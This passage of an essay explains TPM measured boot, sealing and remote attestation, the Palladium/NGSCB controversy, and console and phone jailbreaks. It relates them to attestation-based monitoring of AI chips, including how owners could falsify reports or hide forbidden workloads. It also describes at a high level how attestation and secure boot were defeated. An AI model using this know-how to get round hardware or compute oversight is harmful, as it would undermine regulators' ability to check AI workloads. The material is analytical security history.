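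In a toy version, measurements are two-digit numbers, and H joins the old value and the measurement into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware's measurement is 42, the boot loader's is 17 and the kernel's is 63. An attacker then alters the boot loader, which changes its measurement to 18.

| Step | Original software | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Computer turns on | 00 | 00 |
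| Firmware (42) | 0042 → 42 | 0042 → 42 |
| Boot loader (17 or 18) | 4217 → 46 | 4218 → 47 |
| Kernel (63) | 4663 → 07 | 4763 → 10 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value changes from 07 to 10 because it depends on every earlier step. It also depends on the order of the steps, so measuring the original kernel before the original boot loader would give 02 instead of 07.

The altered boot loader could submit 63 as the kernel's measurement while loading something else. But the firmware measured the boot loader before running it, so the record still shows that the boot loader was altered. The record is therefore only as reliable as the code that makes the first measurement, which is the root of trust.

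With this toy formula, the attacker could restore the final value by submitting 60 as the kernel's measurement, since 4760 also leaves a remainder of 07. Real hashes are 160 or 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen value.

The final value doesn't show which programs produced it, so the computer also keeps a log of the measurements. Anyone who has the log can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the value in the register.

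### Sealing a key to a state

A TPM can seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the same TPM will decrypt it only while certain registers hold particular values. BitLocker uses sealing to tie a disk's key to the start-up record. If a thief installs a boot loader designed to steal the key, the registers change and the TPM won't decrypt the key. Moving the disk to another computer doesn't help the thief, because only the original TPM can decrypt the key.

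In *A short introduction to TPMs*, the Linux developer Matthew Garrett (writing as mjg59, 2013) called choosing which registers must match a balancing act. One register normally holds the hash of the firmware. If BitLocker includes it, the user needs a recovery key after every firmware update, but if BitLocker leaves it out, an attacker can replace the firmware without changing any value that the TPM checks.

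Sealing is much easier to use than attestation because it doesn't involve an outside party. The TPM compares the computer's current state with an earlier one, so nobody has to decide which software is acceptable.

### Sending the record to someone else

In remote attestation, the TPM and the remote party exchange messages as follows:

1. The remote party sends a random number and a list of the registers it wants to see.
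2. The TPM signs the register values and the random number with a private key.
3. The computer sends the signed values, a certificate for the key, and the log.
4. The remote party checks the certificate and the signature. It also checks the random number, which shows that the report is not an old one.
5. The remote party repeats the calculation in the log and compares the measurements with its reference values, the hashes of software it accepts.

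The certificate must show that the key belongs to a real TPM, not a program imitating one. Each TPM therefore has a unique endorsement key, which the manufacturer normally creates and certifies. But if a TPM signed every report with this key, a bank, a shop and a video site could work out that they were all dealing with the same PC. *Challenges for Trusted Computing* (Balfe, Gallery and colleagues, 2008) compares the endorsement key to a "super-cookie".

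To avoid this, the TPM signs reports with other keys, called attestation identity keys. It can create as many as the owner wants, so each website can see a different one. The Trusted Computing Group specified two ways to show that such a key comes from a real TPM.

One scheme uses a privacy certificate authority. The computer sends the authority its new identity key along with its endorsement certificate. The authority checks them and certifies the identity key, and websites receive only this new certificate. But the authority can link all of a PC's identity keys to each other. Garrett pointed out that anyone who broke into the authority could forge reports as well as trace users. Balfe and colleagues couldn't see what business model would support such an authority, and Garrett found in 2013 that no trusted public one existed.

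The other scheme, direct anonymous attestation, withholds this information from the authority. The TPM creates a secret number and disguises it mathematically, and an issuer certifies the disguised number. When the TPM later introduces a new identity key, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it has a certificate for its secret. The proof convinces the website without revealing either the certificate or the secret, and even the issuer can't tell which TPM made it. That makes revocation harder, because if someone steals a TPM's endorsement key, the issuer can't identify the anonymous certificate that belongs to it.

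### Why outsiders rarely relied on the reports

Because a hash doesn't describe how a file behaves, the remote party needs reference values for everything it will accept. The Trusted Computing Group expected developers to publish these values as they wrote their software. A bank that wanted to check its customers' PCs would have had to collect them from makers of firmware, graphics cards, operating systems and drivers, and add new ones after every update.

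The number of acceptable combinations also grows quickly with each added component. If a PC has ten measured components and each has five acceptable versions, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, acceptable combinations. An eleventh component would raise this to almost 49 million. A remote party that looked only at the final register value would need a reference value for each combination.

With the log, the remote party can check each component separately, which reduces the task to 50 reference values. But it still has to know whether versions that are safe individually are also safe together, and be able to interpret the log. Garrett's *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* describes a machine whose log didn't match the value in one of its registers. The log contained an unexpected measurement from Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the firmware's signature. Garrett had previously seen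 Boot Guard use only a different register. A remote party that hadn't investigated this couldn't have known whether the machine was secure.

Balfe and colleagues warned that installing the same patches in a different order could produce a different configuration of the same program. If every order gave a different result, ten patches could produce more than 3.6 million configurations. Programs also load shared libraries while running, so a measurement made beforehand may miss part of their code.

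Balfe and colleagues thought the certificates were perhaps an even bigger obstacle. In the full scheme, the TPM's manufacturer certified the TPM with an endorsement certificate, the PC's manufacturer certified that it had installed the TPM correctly, and a testing laboratory certified that the design met the specification. Each relied on the others' checks, but nobody had settled who would be liable for a mistake. In 2008, only Infineon's TPMs came with endorsement certificates, and Balfe and colleagues knew of no PC that had the other two kinds. Five years later, Garrett could add only STMicro to the list of manufacturers that supplied endorsement certificates.

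Revocation would have been difficult as well. If an owner extracted the keys from one TPM, a program could use them to forge convincing reports about any PC. An authority might notice an unusual number of certificate requests from that TPM. It would then have to warn every other authority, and they would have to cancel all the certificates that depended on the stolen key. An authority that cut off an honest customer by mistake might face a lawsuit. It was also unclear who would pay for routine checks on whether certificates were still valid, since one check could involve five authorities.

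Even perfect certificates and reference values would miss malware that arrived after the measurements, because the registers wouldn't change. Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018) proposed looking for signs of tampering while Windows was running, using checks that ran in an area the kernel couldn't alter. Its suggested uses included banking apps and anti-cheating systems. Such checks can catch some later attacks, but only if someone has worked out in advance what tampering would look like.

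### Attesting to properties instead of files

In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a PC attest to what its software does. A trusted third party would examine a configuration and certify that it had some property, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory. The PC would then prove that it had a certified configuration, and the remote party wouldn't need to know which one. Sealed keys could also stay usable after an update, provided the new version had the same property.

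Balfe and colleagues replied that this only moves the problem to the third party, which still has to evaluate those configurations and repeat the work after each patch. If evaluation were expensive, perhaps only a few rich organisations could get their software certified, which would put less common systems at a disadvantage. It was also unclear which properties anyone could certify in practice. They did think it was better to leave the work to a few specialists than to expect every bank or shop to do it.

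Microsoft later took a more modest approach that avoided having to recognise every file. *Control the health of Windows devices* describes a cloud service for PCs that an organisation manages. The service uses the start-up measurements to report a few facts, such as whether Secure Boot and BitLocker are on, which management software can then check against the organisation's rules.

Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) announced a similar check that any app can use. The check covers eight protections, including Secure Boot and blocks on unsigned drivers and on drivers with known flaws. A PC reports "true" only if all eight are active. Turning one off requires a restart, so an app has to run the check only once. The app can accept a local result or have its own server verify a signed one.

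This avoids the millions of combinations because Windows checks settings instead of identifying every program, but the answer contains much less information. A PC can have all eight protections active and still be running malware that got past them.

### From shipped to switched on

Wilson (2011) reported that more than 500 million PCs had TPMs by September 2011, but most large organisations weren't using them. At about that time, the security news site Dark Reading cited estimates that 99% of TPMs were switched off. Steven Sprague, head of the TPM company Wave Systems, said the industry consensus was that no more than 1–2% were in use.

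These percentages are rough, because nobody had a way to count active TPMs and Sprague's company stood to gain if more organisations turned them on, but other evidence points the same way. At a trusted computing conference Wilson attended, a speaker asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up. Nobody did, although the room was full of its supporters. The two large deployments Sprague mentioned there, at PricewaterhouseCoopers and BASF, covered about 165,000 PCs and devices, or 0.03% of 500 million.

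According to Sprague, most of the managers that Wave Systems visited didn't know that their PCs had TPMs. Balfe and colleagues noted that to use a TPM, users had to change a firmware setting, choose an owner password, select types of keys and register some of them with a certificate system. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, argued that the whole approach was out of date because employees increasingly chose their own devices and apps.

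Disk encryption gave people a better reason to use the TPM, because it protected the owner's data and didn't depend on anyone else adopting it. In 2013, Garrett called disk encryption probably the best example of what a TPM was for, and thought attestation was too impractical to restrict what users could do.

Microsoft has required a TPM in all Windows-certified systems since 2015, according to Dark Reading's *New CPU baseline for Windows 11 will ensure better security Microsoft says*. In 2025 the trade press was still citing a count of more than two billion devices with TPMs, but that count dates from about 2021 (Trusted Computing Group's *What is TPM 2.0*), so it is best read as a minimum.

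Software developers still made little use of TPMs. Operating systems used them for some security features, but other companies' programs usually didn't. *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* (2025), the abstract of a Linux Plumbers Conference talk, described adoption as "quite low" and attributed this partly to competing software libraries and the lack of a standard format for keys.

### The Windows 11 requirement

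In June 2021, Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0. Microsoft argued that PCs needed hardware protection for encryption keys and passwords, and said business customers could use the TPM to attest to the health of their devices. The rule gave owners who wanted Windows 11 a reason to have a TPM, even if they didn't want attestation or know about it.

Tom's Guide's *Microsoft justifies Windows 11 TPM 2.0 requirement in new video* noted that the TPM requirement excluded some fairly recent PCs. It is hard to say how many PCs it excluded on its own, because Windows 11 also required a processor from a list Microsoft published. David Weston of Microsoft told Dark Reading that every processor on the list already came with TPM 2.0. Most PCs without TPM 2.0 would therefore have failed the processor requirement anyway.

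Five years later, Windows 11 ran on more than 70% of Windows PCs (Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans*, 2026). *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) put Windows 10's share at 16.9% in July. That figure came from Lansweeper, an IT asset-management company, so it may mainly describe organisations' PCs (TechSpot's *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10*, 2026).

Neither figure separates PCs that can't run Windows 11 from PCs whose owners don't want it. Reluctance seems common. In June 2026, Microsoft extended support for Windows 10 into 2027, and 68% of the readers who answered a Windows Central poll said they would keep using it (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer*). Still, Microsoft's rule let software companies expect a working TPM in most Windows PCs, which they couldn't in 2011.

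### Games that ask for a report

Game publishers were among the first to use remote attestation against unwilling owners on a large scale. Kicevski (2026) reported in *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0* that this very popular game needed a TPM on Windows. Activision extended its TPM requirement from *Black Ops 7* to *Warzone* in December 2025, and its *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and Secure Boot for Call of Duty* now also lists *Modern Warfare 4*.

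Some games check these settings only on the player's own PC. Garrett warned in 2013 that such local checks were easy to defeat, since the owner can alter the program that runs the check or give it false data. Activision gave the same reason for having Microsoft's servers verify the report.

Activision avoided most of the problems that Balfe and colleagues had described, because it mainly checks two settings and doesn't need a reference value for every driver. Mistakes also matter less than they would for a bank, since an honest player who fails the check loses access to some matches, not to their money. Honest players have a reason to cooperate because they want fewer cheaters in their games.

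One failing PC disqualifies everyone in a group of friends. Activision says few players fail, which suggests that most complied, though that count would leave out anyone who gave up playing.

A determined cheater may still get round attestation. A commenter asked Garrett what would prevent someone from using a clean PC to answer for a modified one, and Garrett replied that nothing would. Some players don't need to alter their PCs because they plug in devices that adjust their aim or button presses. Activision has to detect these devices by looking for play beyond normal human ability.

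Microsoft's baseline check could spread attestation beyond games, because companies will no longer have to build their own checks. According to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026), the companies testing it include Adobe, the password manager 1Password and Schoolyear, which makes exam software and checks students' PCs before an exam starts. None of these companies has announced that it will lock out PCs that fail, and Microsoft doesn't plan a general release until 2027.

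Lockouts would affect some people who had done nothing suspicious. Owners who turned off Secure Boot to install Linux would fail attestation. So would those who followed Microsoft's 2022 suggestion to turn off memory integrity, a security feature, to make games run faster.

### Where attestation took hold

Balfe and colleagues expected attestation to work better inside a single organisation, which has fewer kinds of software to recognise, can issue its own certificates and can hire people to manage them. By 2013, some companies were using TPMs to allow only company PCs onto their internal networks. Cloud operators had also begun to check that servers were in a known state before giving them work.

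Phones are a consumer product with some of the same advantages. A phone's maker usually controls its hardware, its start-up keys and its system updates, so there are far fewer acceptable states than on a PC. On Android, Google runs a verification service, Play Integrity, which many banking apps use to check that a phone is running certified software. Google gives the bank a simple verdict, so the bank doesn't have to maintain reference values for thousands of models.

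Cloud servers can be simpler still if the operator chooses all the software. The messaging service Signal began using attestation in 2017 to help users find their contacts privately. Its servers processed the contacts in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. The app checked that this area was running the expected open-source code before sending any contacts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices, works similarly. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* explains that Apple publishes every version of the software for inspection, and that the user's device decides whether to accept a server.

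Signal and Apple each had only a few programs to identify, and they could publish the reference values themselves. They also wanted the check to succeed, because it helped persuade users to trust them with private data. AI chips in data centres would share the first advantage, but a company that wanted to hide a forbidden workload would have the opposite motive.

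## The public dispute over trusted computing

Few outside services ever asked home users' PCs for attestation reports, but in 2002 many people feared that these reports would soon be compulsory in practice. The fear arose from Palladium, Microsoft's plan to give the PC a protected area for sensitive programs. The public first heard of it from a *Newsweek* cover story dated 1 July 2002, according to Hinde's *Trusted Computing* (2004), a thesis on the dispute. Angry protests followed. In January 2003, Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB).

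### What Palladium would have added to the PC

A Palladium PC would have run ordinary Windows, with all its drivers and programs, alongside a small kernel called the nexus, which would have run protected programs called agents. *A Trusted Open Platform*, by England, Lampson and colleagues, explained why Microsoft's engineers wanted a separate kernel. Mainstream operating systems contained tens of millions of lines of code, including drivers from many companies, and kept changing, so a small nexus would be easier to check.

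Microsoft (2003) described four features:

- **Isolation:** neither Windows nor any other program could read or change an agent's memory.
- **Sealed storage:** an agent could encrypt data so that only that agent, or another one it named, could open it.
- **Protected input and output:** keystrokes would travel to the agent in encrypted form, and other programs couldn't copy what it displayed.
- **Attestation:** the PC could prove to an outsider which nexus and agent it was running.

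For example, a share-trading program could seal the password that authorised trades. A virus could still infect Windows, but neither the virus nor a copy of the trading program it had altered could read the password.

Palladium's nexus could start days after Windows did, and attestation covered only the protected side of the PC. Peter Biddle, a Microsoft manager who had worked on Palladium since 1997, told a cryptography mailing list in August 2002 that a service could identify the agent it was dealing with but not what else was running. A bank would therefore have needed reference values only for a nexus and an agent, which would have avoided much of the trouble with attesting to whole PCs.

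The design required changes to the processor, chipset, graphics and USB hardware, and a new version of the TPM. Even so, it did not aim to stop an owner who was willing to attack the hardware, as Microsoft (2003) said explicitly in its *Technical FAQ*. England and colleagues explained that the design had this limit because protection against tampering costs money and most attacks on users came through software.

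### Lock-in and competition

Some of the early alarm was mistaken. Schoen, himself a critic, pointed out that neither Palladium nor the TPM would prevent a PC from running Linux or any other program. The more serious objections were about what other people could demand once PCs had these features.

Anderson thought software companies would use trusted computing to trap their customers. In 2003, a law firm that wanted to switch from Microsoft Office to its free rival OpenOffice had to install the software, train its staff and convert its files. If the firm held protected documents from a thousand clients, it would also need each client's permission to move them. Anderson cited an economic theory that a software company's value roughly equals the total cost of its customers switching to competitors. By that theory, a company like Microsoft could grow faster than a mature market only by making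 it harder for customers to leave.

Printer makers had been doing something similar since 1996, putting chips in ink cartridges so that printers could reject other companies' ink. Most software companies couldn't afford to develop hardware for this purpose, but trusted computing would have supplied it.

Microsoft replied that anyone could write an agent without its approval, and that only the user would decide which agents ran. Biddle called Palladium a "massive de-centralization of trust". These replies answered the fear that Microsoft would approve all software, but not Anderson's argument about how each company would treat its own customers. Microsoft acknowledged that a program could refuse to run without a signed licence. It also said patents covered much of the design, and it was too early to say how open-source developers could use it.

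Anderson warned that by 2008 the costs of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable". That was wrong for PCs. By the industry's own estimates, nearly all TPMs were still switched off in 2011. But Anderson had assumed that Palladium or something like it would be in use, so the failed forecast is weak evidence against the economic argument. Apple later gained great power over rival software on the iPhone through code signing, without needing attestation.

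### Loss of control

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, made a broader objection in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, a 2002 essay that he later updated. He argued that trusted computing, which he called "treacherous computing", would make PCs obey large companies instead of their owners. Programs would keep downloading new rules and enforcing them. He warned that a government that disliked a document could order every PC to stop opening it, and that an employer could send an improper instruction in an email that expired before anyone could use it as evidence. Free operating systems might not run.

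Microsoft denied that NGSCB could delete files or block an operating system, since the security chip took no part in starting Windows or Linux. Schoen agreed that remote deletion wasn't part of the design. But if a software company built deletion into a program, the user couldn't remove it without failing attestation. Stallman was also writing about proposals other than Palladium, including a failed US bill that would have made such technology compulsory.

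Stallman has since changed his assessment twice. In 2015, he called the TPM "a total failure" as a means of enforcing copy protection and saw no immediate reason to avoid PCs that had one. In 2022, he wrote that the threat had become real with TPM 2.0. His main example was Android, where Google's attestation service prevents some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. This is good evidence that companies will turn away device owners because of the operating system they chose, but weaker evidence about the TPM, because Android phones use other security hardware.

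### "Secure for whom?"

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2002) was less hostile. In *Crypto-Gram*, he liked much of what Microsoft had described, including its privacy controls, but admitted that the details were still uncertain. He doubted that Microsoft would dare to block Linux. He worried that owners would have less control in practice than in theory. Microsoft said owners could prevent other people from setting up protected areas on their PCs. Schneier thought the National Security Agency could insist on this, but that ordinary users who did so would lose access to too much of the internet.

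Schneier believed that Microsoft cared most about film and music companies, which might otherwise keep their work off Windows. Roger Kay, an analyst at the research firm IDC, similarly said in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* that Microsoft saw the project as a "ticket to Hollywood". Microsoft insisted that NGSCB was not a copy-protection system, though it agreed that other companies could build one on it.

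Much of the disagreement was about what it means for owners to control their computers. Microsoft said owners were in control because they chose which programs and rules to accept. But it also explained that copy-protection systems aim to enforce rules even if the owner accepts them and later tries to break them. Schneier argued that even the original choice to accept the rules might not be free.

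An IBM employee offered a different defence in *tcpa rebuttal*, a reply to Anderson. The employee thought copy protection was "stupid", but compared blaming the hardware for copy protection to banning encryption because terrorists use it. This is a reasonable defence of isolation and sealed storage, but it doesn't settle whether attestation had to work against the computer's owner. Schoen thought engineers could change attestation so that it didn't.

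### Owner override

Schoen gave several examples of what attestation would put at risk. Microsoft's MSN website had briefly refused to serve other companies' browsers, but users got in by setting their browsers to identify as Microsoft's. Samba, a free program, lets other computers share files with Windows PCs by imitating a Windows server. With attestation, a website could detect that a browser was misidentifying itself, and Windows could refuse to connect to Samba.

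Supporters of the TPM design replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen expected services to penalize owners who refused, and proposed an "owner override". This would let an owner who was physically at the PC make it report that it was running any software the owner chose, even if it was not. The hardware would sign this report like any other.

| Who changed the software | Ordinary report | Report with owner override |
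|---|---|---|
| A virus | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| The PC's owner | Reveals the change | Can hide the change |
| An employee using a company's PC | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |

A virus couldn't use the override because that requires physical presence, and an employee couldn't because the company, as the owner, would hold the necessary password. Attestation would therefore still protect owners from intruders, and companies could still control their own PCs.

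Override would make attestation useless for enforcing an outsider's rules. Suppose a film shop sells only to people with an approved player, and 10% of its customers use a modified one that makes copies. With ordinary attestation, the shop can identify and refuse them. With override, they can all send the same report as the honest customers, so a customer whose report shows an approved player is still 10% likely to have a modified one.

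Schoen was willing to accept that override would prevent attestation from stopping cheating in online games or guaranteeing the results of calculations on strangers' computers. Override would also prevent a regulator from relying on AI chips to report forbidden workloads, since the chips' owner could order a false report.

The Trusted Computing Group never added owner override to the TPM. In 2005, it published principles that opposed coercing people into using the TPM, but these didn't stop a bank or website from demanding a report. In *Trusted Computing Best Practices*, Schneier (2005) asked why the group was delaying similar principles for software. He suspected that Microsoft didn't want them to apply to Windows Vista, but acknowledged that someone still needed to investigate.

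### Why Microsoft cut NGSCB back

Some observers doubted early on that customers would want NGSCB. *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?* (Fisher, 2003) reported that security experts and potential customers thought it might be more useful to Microsoft and its partners than to users. A month later, *Secure PC Effort Continues* (Directions on Microsoft, 2003) warned that hardware makers might not want to redesign their products for a system that customers might not buy. By late 2003, Microsoft had limited the first version to certain business applications, according to IT World Canada.

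In May 2004, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft had shelved the project. Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager, said that customers and software companies didn't want to rewrite their programs for it. Old programs would still have run on an NGSCB PC, but only programs with a specially written agent would have gained any protection. Meanwhile, Microsoft was adding support for No Execute, a processor feature that blocks a common kind of attack. Juarez said that the two projects weren't connected, but that Microsoft hadn't foreseen such advances in hardware.

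The next day, Juarez denied that Microsoft had cancelled NGSCB in eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004). He said that Microsoft was redesigning it so that existing programs could use it, and still planned to include a first version in Longhorn, the next Windows release. He gave Fisher the same explanation in *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (2004): "We initially required a lot of application rewrite."

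Microsoft promised details by the end of 2004 but didn't provide them. In 2005, it told IT World Canada that Longhorn would contain only a small part of the plan, chiefly Secure Startup, which protected the data on a lost or stolen laptop. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, called this "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan". Microsoft released Secure Startup in Windows Vista as BitLocker. Schoen reported that Longhorn would not support remote attestation.

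Some critics thought their campaign had worked. In the eWeek column *Dont Trust Trusted Computing*, Rapoza (2005) said that Microsoft had seemed worried by the criticism, had pulled back some of its plans and had talked about them less. CBS News observed at the time that the part of the plans that survived was relatively uncontroversial.

But along with attestation, Microsoft dropped protected keyboards and isolated agents, which Schoen had considered useful for security. Cost explains this better than the backlash does, because these features needed new hardware and rewritten programs. Secure Startup needed a TPM but didn't require other companies to change their programs. Microsoft brought back an isolated kernel in Windows 10 in 2015. By then, ordinary processors could separate two systems on one PC, and Microsoft used the isolated area mainly to protect parts of Windows itself.

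Longhorn's delays probably contributed. In August 2004, Microsoft removed another major feature, a new file storage system, so that it could release Longhorn in 2006.

Cost and weak demand are therefore the better-supported explanation. Nobody can say how much the criticism reduced demand, because a business that distrusted Microsoft and one that didn't want to pay for new software would both have declined to adopt NGSCB. Microsoft also had an obvious reason to talk about programming work rather than distrust.

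### Clipper, Intel's serial number and Web Environment Integrity

Critics of Palladium often compared it to the Clipper chip. In the mailing-list post that Biddle was answering, the cryptographer Adam Back called Palladium and the TPM the biggest coming risk to personal freedom since Clipper. The US government announced Clipper in 1993 as a voluntary standard for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The government bought thousands of Clipper phones, but almost nobody else wanted them, and the plan was defunct by 1996. Buyers could get encryption elsewhere without a government-held key, so it is hard to tell how much of Clipper's failure was due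 to the protests and how much to a lack of demand.

Intel's processor serial number is a clearer case of backlash. In January 1999, Intel announced that each Pentium III would have a unique number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel agreed to ship the feature switched off. A German computer magazine soon reported that software could turn it back on without the user's knowledge. In 2000, Intel said that its next generation of processors would not have the number. The feature was already in the chips and cost very little, so expense can't explain why Intel dropped it.

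Anderson believed that Intel had meant the serial number as a first step towards trusted computing, and that after the protests Intel formed an industry consortium for "safety in numbers". Microsoft distinguished NGSCB from the serial number, which any program could read. Under NGSCB, the user would have to approve any use of the PC's permanent key.

The most recent dispute was about browsers. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request a signed report on a visitor's browser and device. They said it would help websites detect bots and fraud. Critics, including the browser makers Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, replied that websites could use it to shut out unusual browsers and operating systems, much as Schoen had predicted 20 years earlier.

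Google's engineers had considered a safeguard that resembled a weak form of owner override. Browsers would withhold the report at random on a small share of visits, so a website that turned away everyone without one would lose some genuine visitors. This would have discouraged lockouts but made the reports less useful against bots. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and suggested a narrower one for media players inside Android apps.

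Google made both the most popular browser and the most popular phone operating system, so it could have introduced Web Environment Integrity with relatively little effort. Public opposition is therefore the most likely reason Google withdrew it. Yet Apple had added a more limited form of attestation to Safari in 2022 with little protest. Apple's version revealed less about the device, and Safari had far fewer users than Chrome, so websites couldn't require Apple's attestation without losing most of their visitors.

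### China's own module

Governments also had reason to worry about who controlled the technology. Anderson told a 2003 symposium in Berlin that a future US president might have one button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all of China's PCs. He admitted this was a slight exaggeration. A TPM can't by itself turn off a PC, but a country whose files and programs depended on foreign companies' keys would be vulnerable if those companies withdrew the keys.

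China already restricted foreign encryption products, and it chose not to rely on the TPM. In 2007, its encryption regulator published a specification for a Chinese equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which did much the same job using Chinese encryption methods. Lenovo and other manufacturers sold PCs with the module in China. The policy also helped Chinese chipmakers, and it isn't clear whether security or industrial policy mattered more.

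The Chinese and international designs later moved closer together. TPM 2.0 let manufacturers choose between encryption methods, including China's, and the Chinese company Nationz made chips that supported them. China could then use the international design with its own encryption and a domestic supplier. China has no such arrangement for Nvidia's AI chips, which its regulators have also questioned over possible hidden controls.

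## Jailbreaking and attacks by the device's owner

Unlike the designers of NGSCB, makers of games consoles and phones had to defend the hardware against its owner, because they earned money from devices that blocked unsigned software even when the owner wanted to run it. Some owners wanted to copy games, while others wanted to install Linux, write their own programs or find out how the device worked.

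### What possession gives an attacker

Someone who holds a device can attack it in ways that a remote attacker can't. They can open it, record the signals between its chips and disturb its power supply until the processor makes a mistake. A remote attacker has to work through the connections the device accepts and may lose access when the owner installs an update, but someone who holds the device can keep it offline so that no update arrives. If they ruin it, they can buy another and continue, because every unit of the same model normally runs the same start-up code.

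Owners can also take as much time as they like. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the attack on that console involved between about 100,000 and several million restarts. Nearly all the attempts could fail, because the attacker needed only one success to learn something that applied to other consoles.

The most lasting flaws are in the root of trust. Makers put a device's first start-up code in read-only memory so that attackers can't change it, but then the makers can't correct it either, so any mistake in it remains for the life of the device.

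### Five devices and how long they held

The table lists the break that did the most damage to each device's start-up or signature checks.

| Device | Launch to break | Who broke it, and why | Flaw | Did the maker recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | 6 months (2001–02) | Andrew Huang, a student at MIT, out of curiosity | A secret key travelled between two chips unencrypted | No, hackers soon broke the revised version too |
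| PlayStation 3 | 4 years (2006–10) | The group fail0verflow, to restore Linux | A mistake in Sony's signing exposed a private key | Partly, with new keys and later models |
| Nintendo Switch | 13 months (2017–18) | Katherine Temkin and, separately, fail0verflow, to run their own software | Read-only code in the Nvidia chip | Only on consoles made from mid-2018 |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X | 2–8 years, depending on the model (2011–19) | A researcher called axi0mX, to help jailbreakers and other researchers | Read-only code in Apple's chips | Only on phones with newer chips, from 2018 |
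| Xbox One | 12 years (2013–26) | Markus Gaasedelen, as security research | Read-only code that failed when the power supply was disturbed | The attack works only on the original model |

Sony at first let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux. In January 2010, George Hotz, already known for jailbreaking the iPhone, announced an attack that started from a Linux installation. Sony responded on 1 April with an update that removed Linux support, and owners who refused the update could no longer play online. In December, fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused a number that should have been different for every signature. The reuse let anyone calculate a private key and sign their own software.

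The group argued that the console went unbroken for four years mainly because the people capable of breaking it could already run Linux on it. Hotz's attack doesn't quite fit this account because it came before the update that removed Linux, although Sony had already left Linux out of a new model in 2009. Still, the removal gave skilled owners a grievance.

The Switch and iPhone flaws were harder to deal with because they were in read-only code. Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by the end of March 2018, and it couldn't repair any of them with an update. The iPhone flaw affected six years' worth of models. According to axi0mX, Apple had revealed the flaw by fixing a similar mistake in a part of the start-up software that it could update. The iPhone attack was more useful to owners than to thieves because it required a cable, its effects disappeared when the phone restarted, and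 it didn't reveal the owner's passcode.

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and for years ran only officially signed games, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*. Its engineers had studied the failures of earlier models. One engineer, Tony Chen, explained the new defences in a 2019 talk (Pure Xbox, 2026). Gaasedelen presented his attack at a conference in March 2026, and TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft can't patch it, but according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, it is too complex for widespread use and would mainly help people who study or preserve the console's software.

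The Xbox One withstood attacks by the public for twelve years, which is good evidence that a careful design can last a long time. It is hard to say how much the design contributed, because fewer people had a reason to attack this console. From 2016, Microsoft let owners pay about $20 to run their own programs in a separate developer mode. Many Xbox One games also came out on PCs, where they were easier to copy.

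### Bans, new models and lawsuits

Console makers could do a lot to limit the damage after a break. In November 2009, Microsoft banned between 600,000 and a million modified Xbox 360s from its online service, according to press estimates. Each Switch had its own key for identifying itself to Nintendo's servers, so Nintendo could ban one console without affecting the rest. New games often required the latest system software, so owners had to choose between playing them and keeping a jailbreak that depended on an older version. New models fixed the hardware flaws, and vulnerable consoles gradually became a smaller share of those in use.

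Makers also went to court. Sony sued Hotz in January 2011 and settled three months later, when Hotz agreed not to attack its products again. Gary Bowser, who helped sell devices for running copied Switch games, received a 40-month prison sentence in the United States in 2022.

These measures kept most customers within the rules, which was enough to protect game sales. That would not be enough for a regulator of AI chips if the few owners who broke the rules had the largest data centres. Bans would also deter chip owners less, because a company can train an AI model without any online service from the chip's maker, whereas a console loses much of its appeal without online play. The company would mainly risk losing repairs and software updates.

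### Jailbreaking and copyright law

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to jailbreaking is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including the software on phones and consoles. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained a copyright exemption for jailbreaking phones in 2010, over Apple's objections. The Copyright Office accepted that owners who changed a phone's software to run other lawful programs were probably making fair use of it. The 2012 exemption left out tablets and consoles. Tablets gained an exemption in 2015, but officials kept refusing a general one for consoles because they expected it to encourage piracy. Since 2021, console owners have had a narrow exemption for replacing a broken disc drive.

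The exemptions protect someone who jailbreaks a device, but they don't legalise selling jailbreaking tools. They also don't require the maker to cooperate, so Apple could keep fixing the flaws that jailbreakers used.

This law would be an awkward basis for protecting checks on AI chips because its purpose is to protect copyrighted works. A rule about AI workloads would probably need its own ban on tampering. A foreign government could ignore either the law or the ban.

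### Attacks on trusted execution environments

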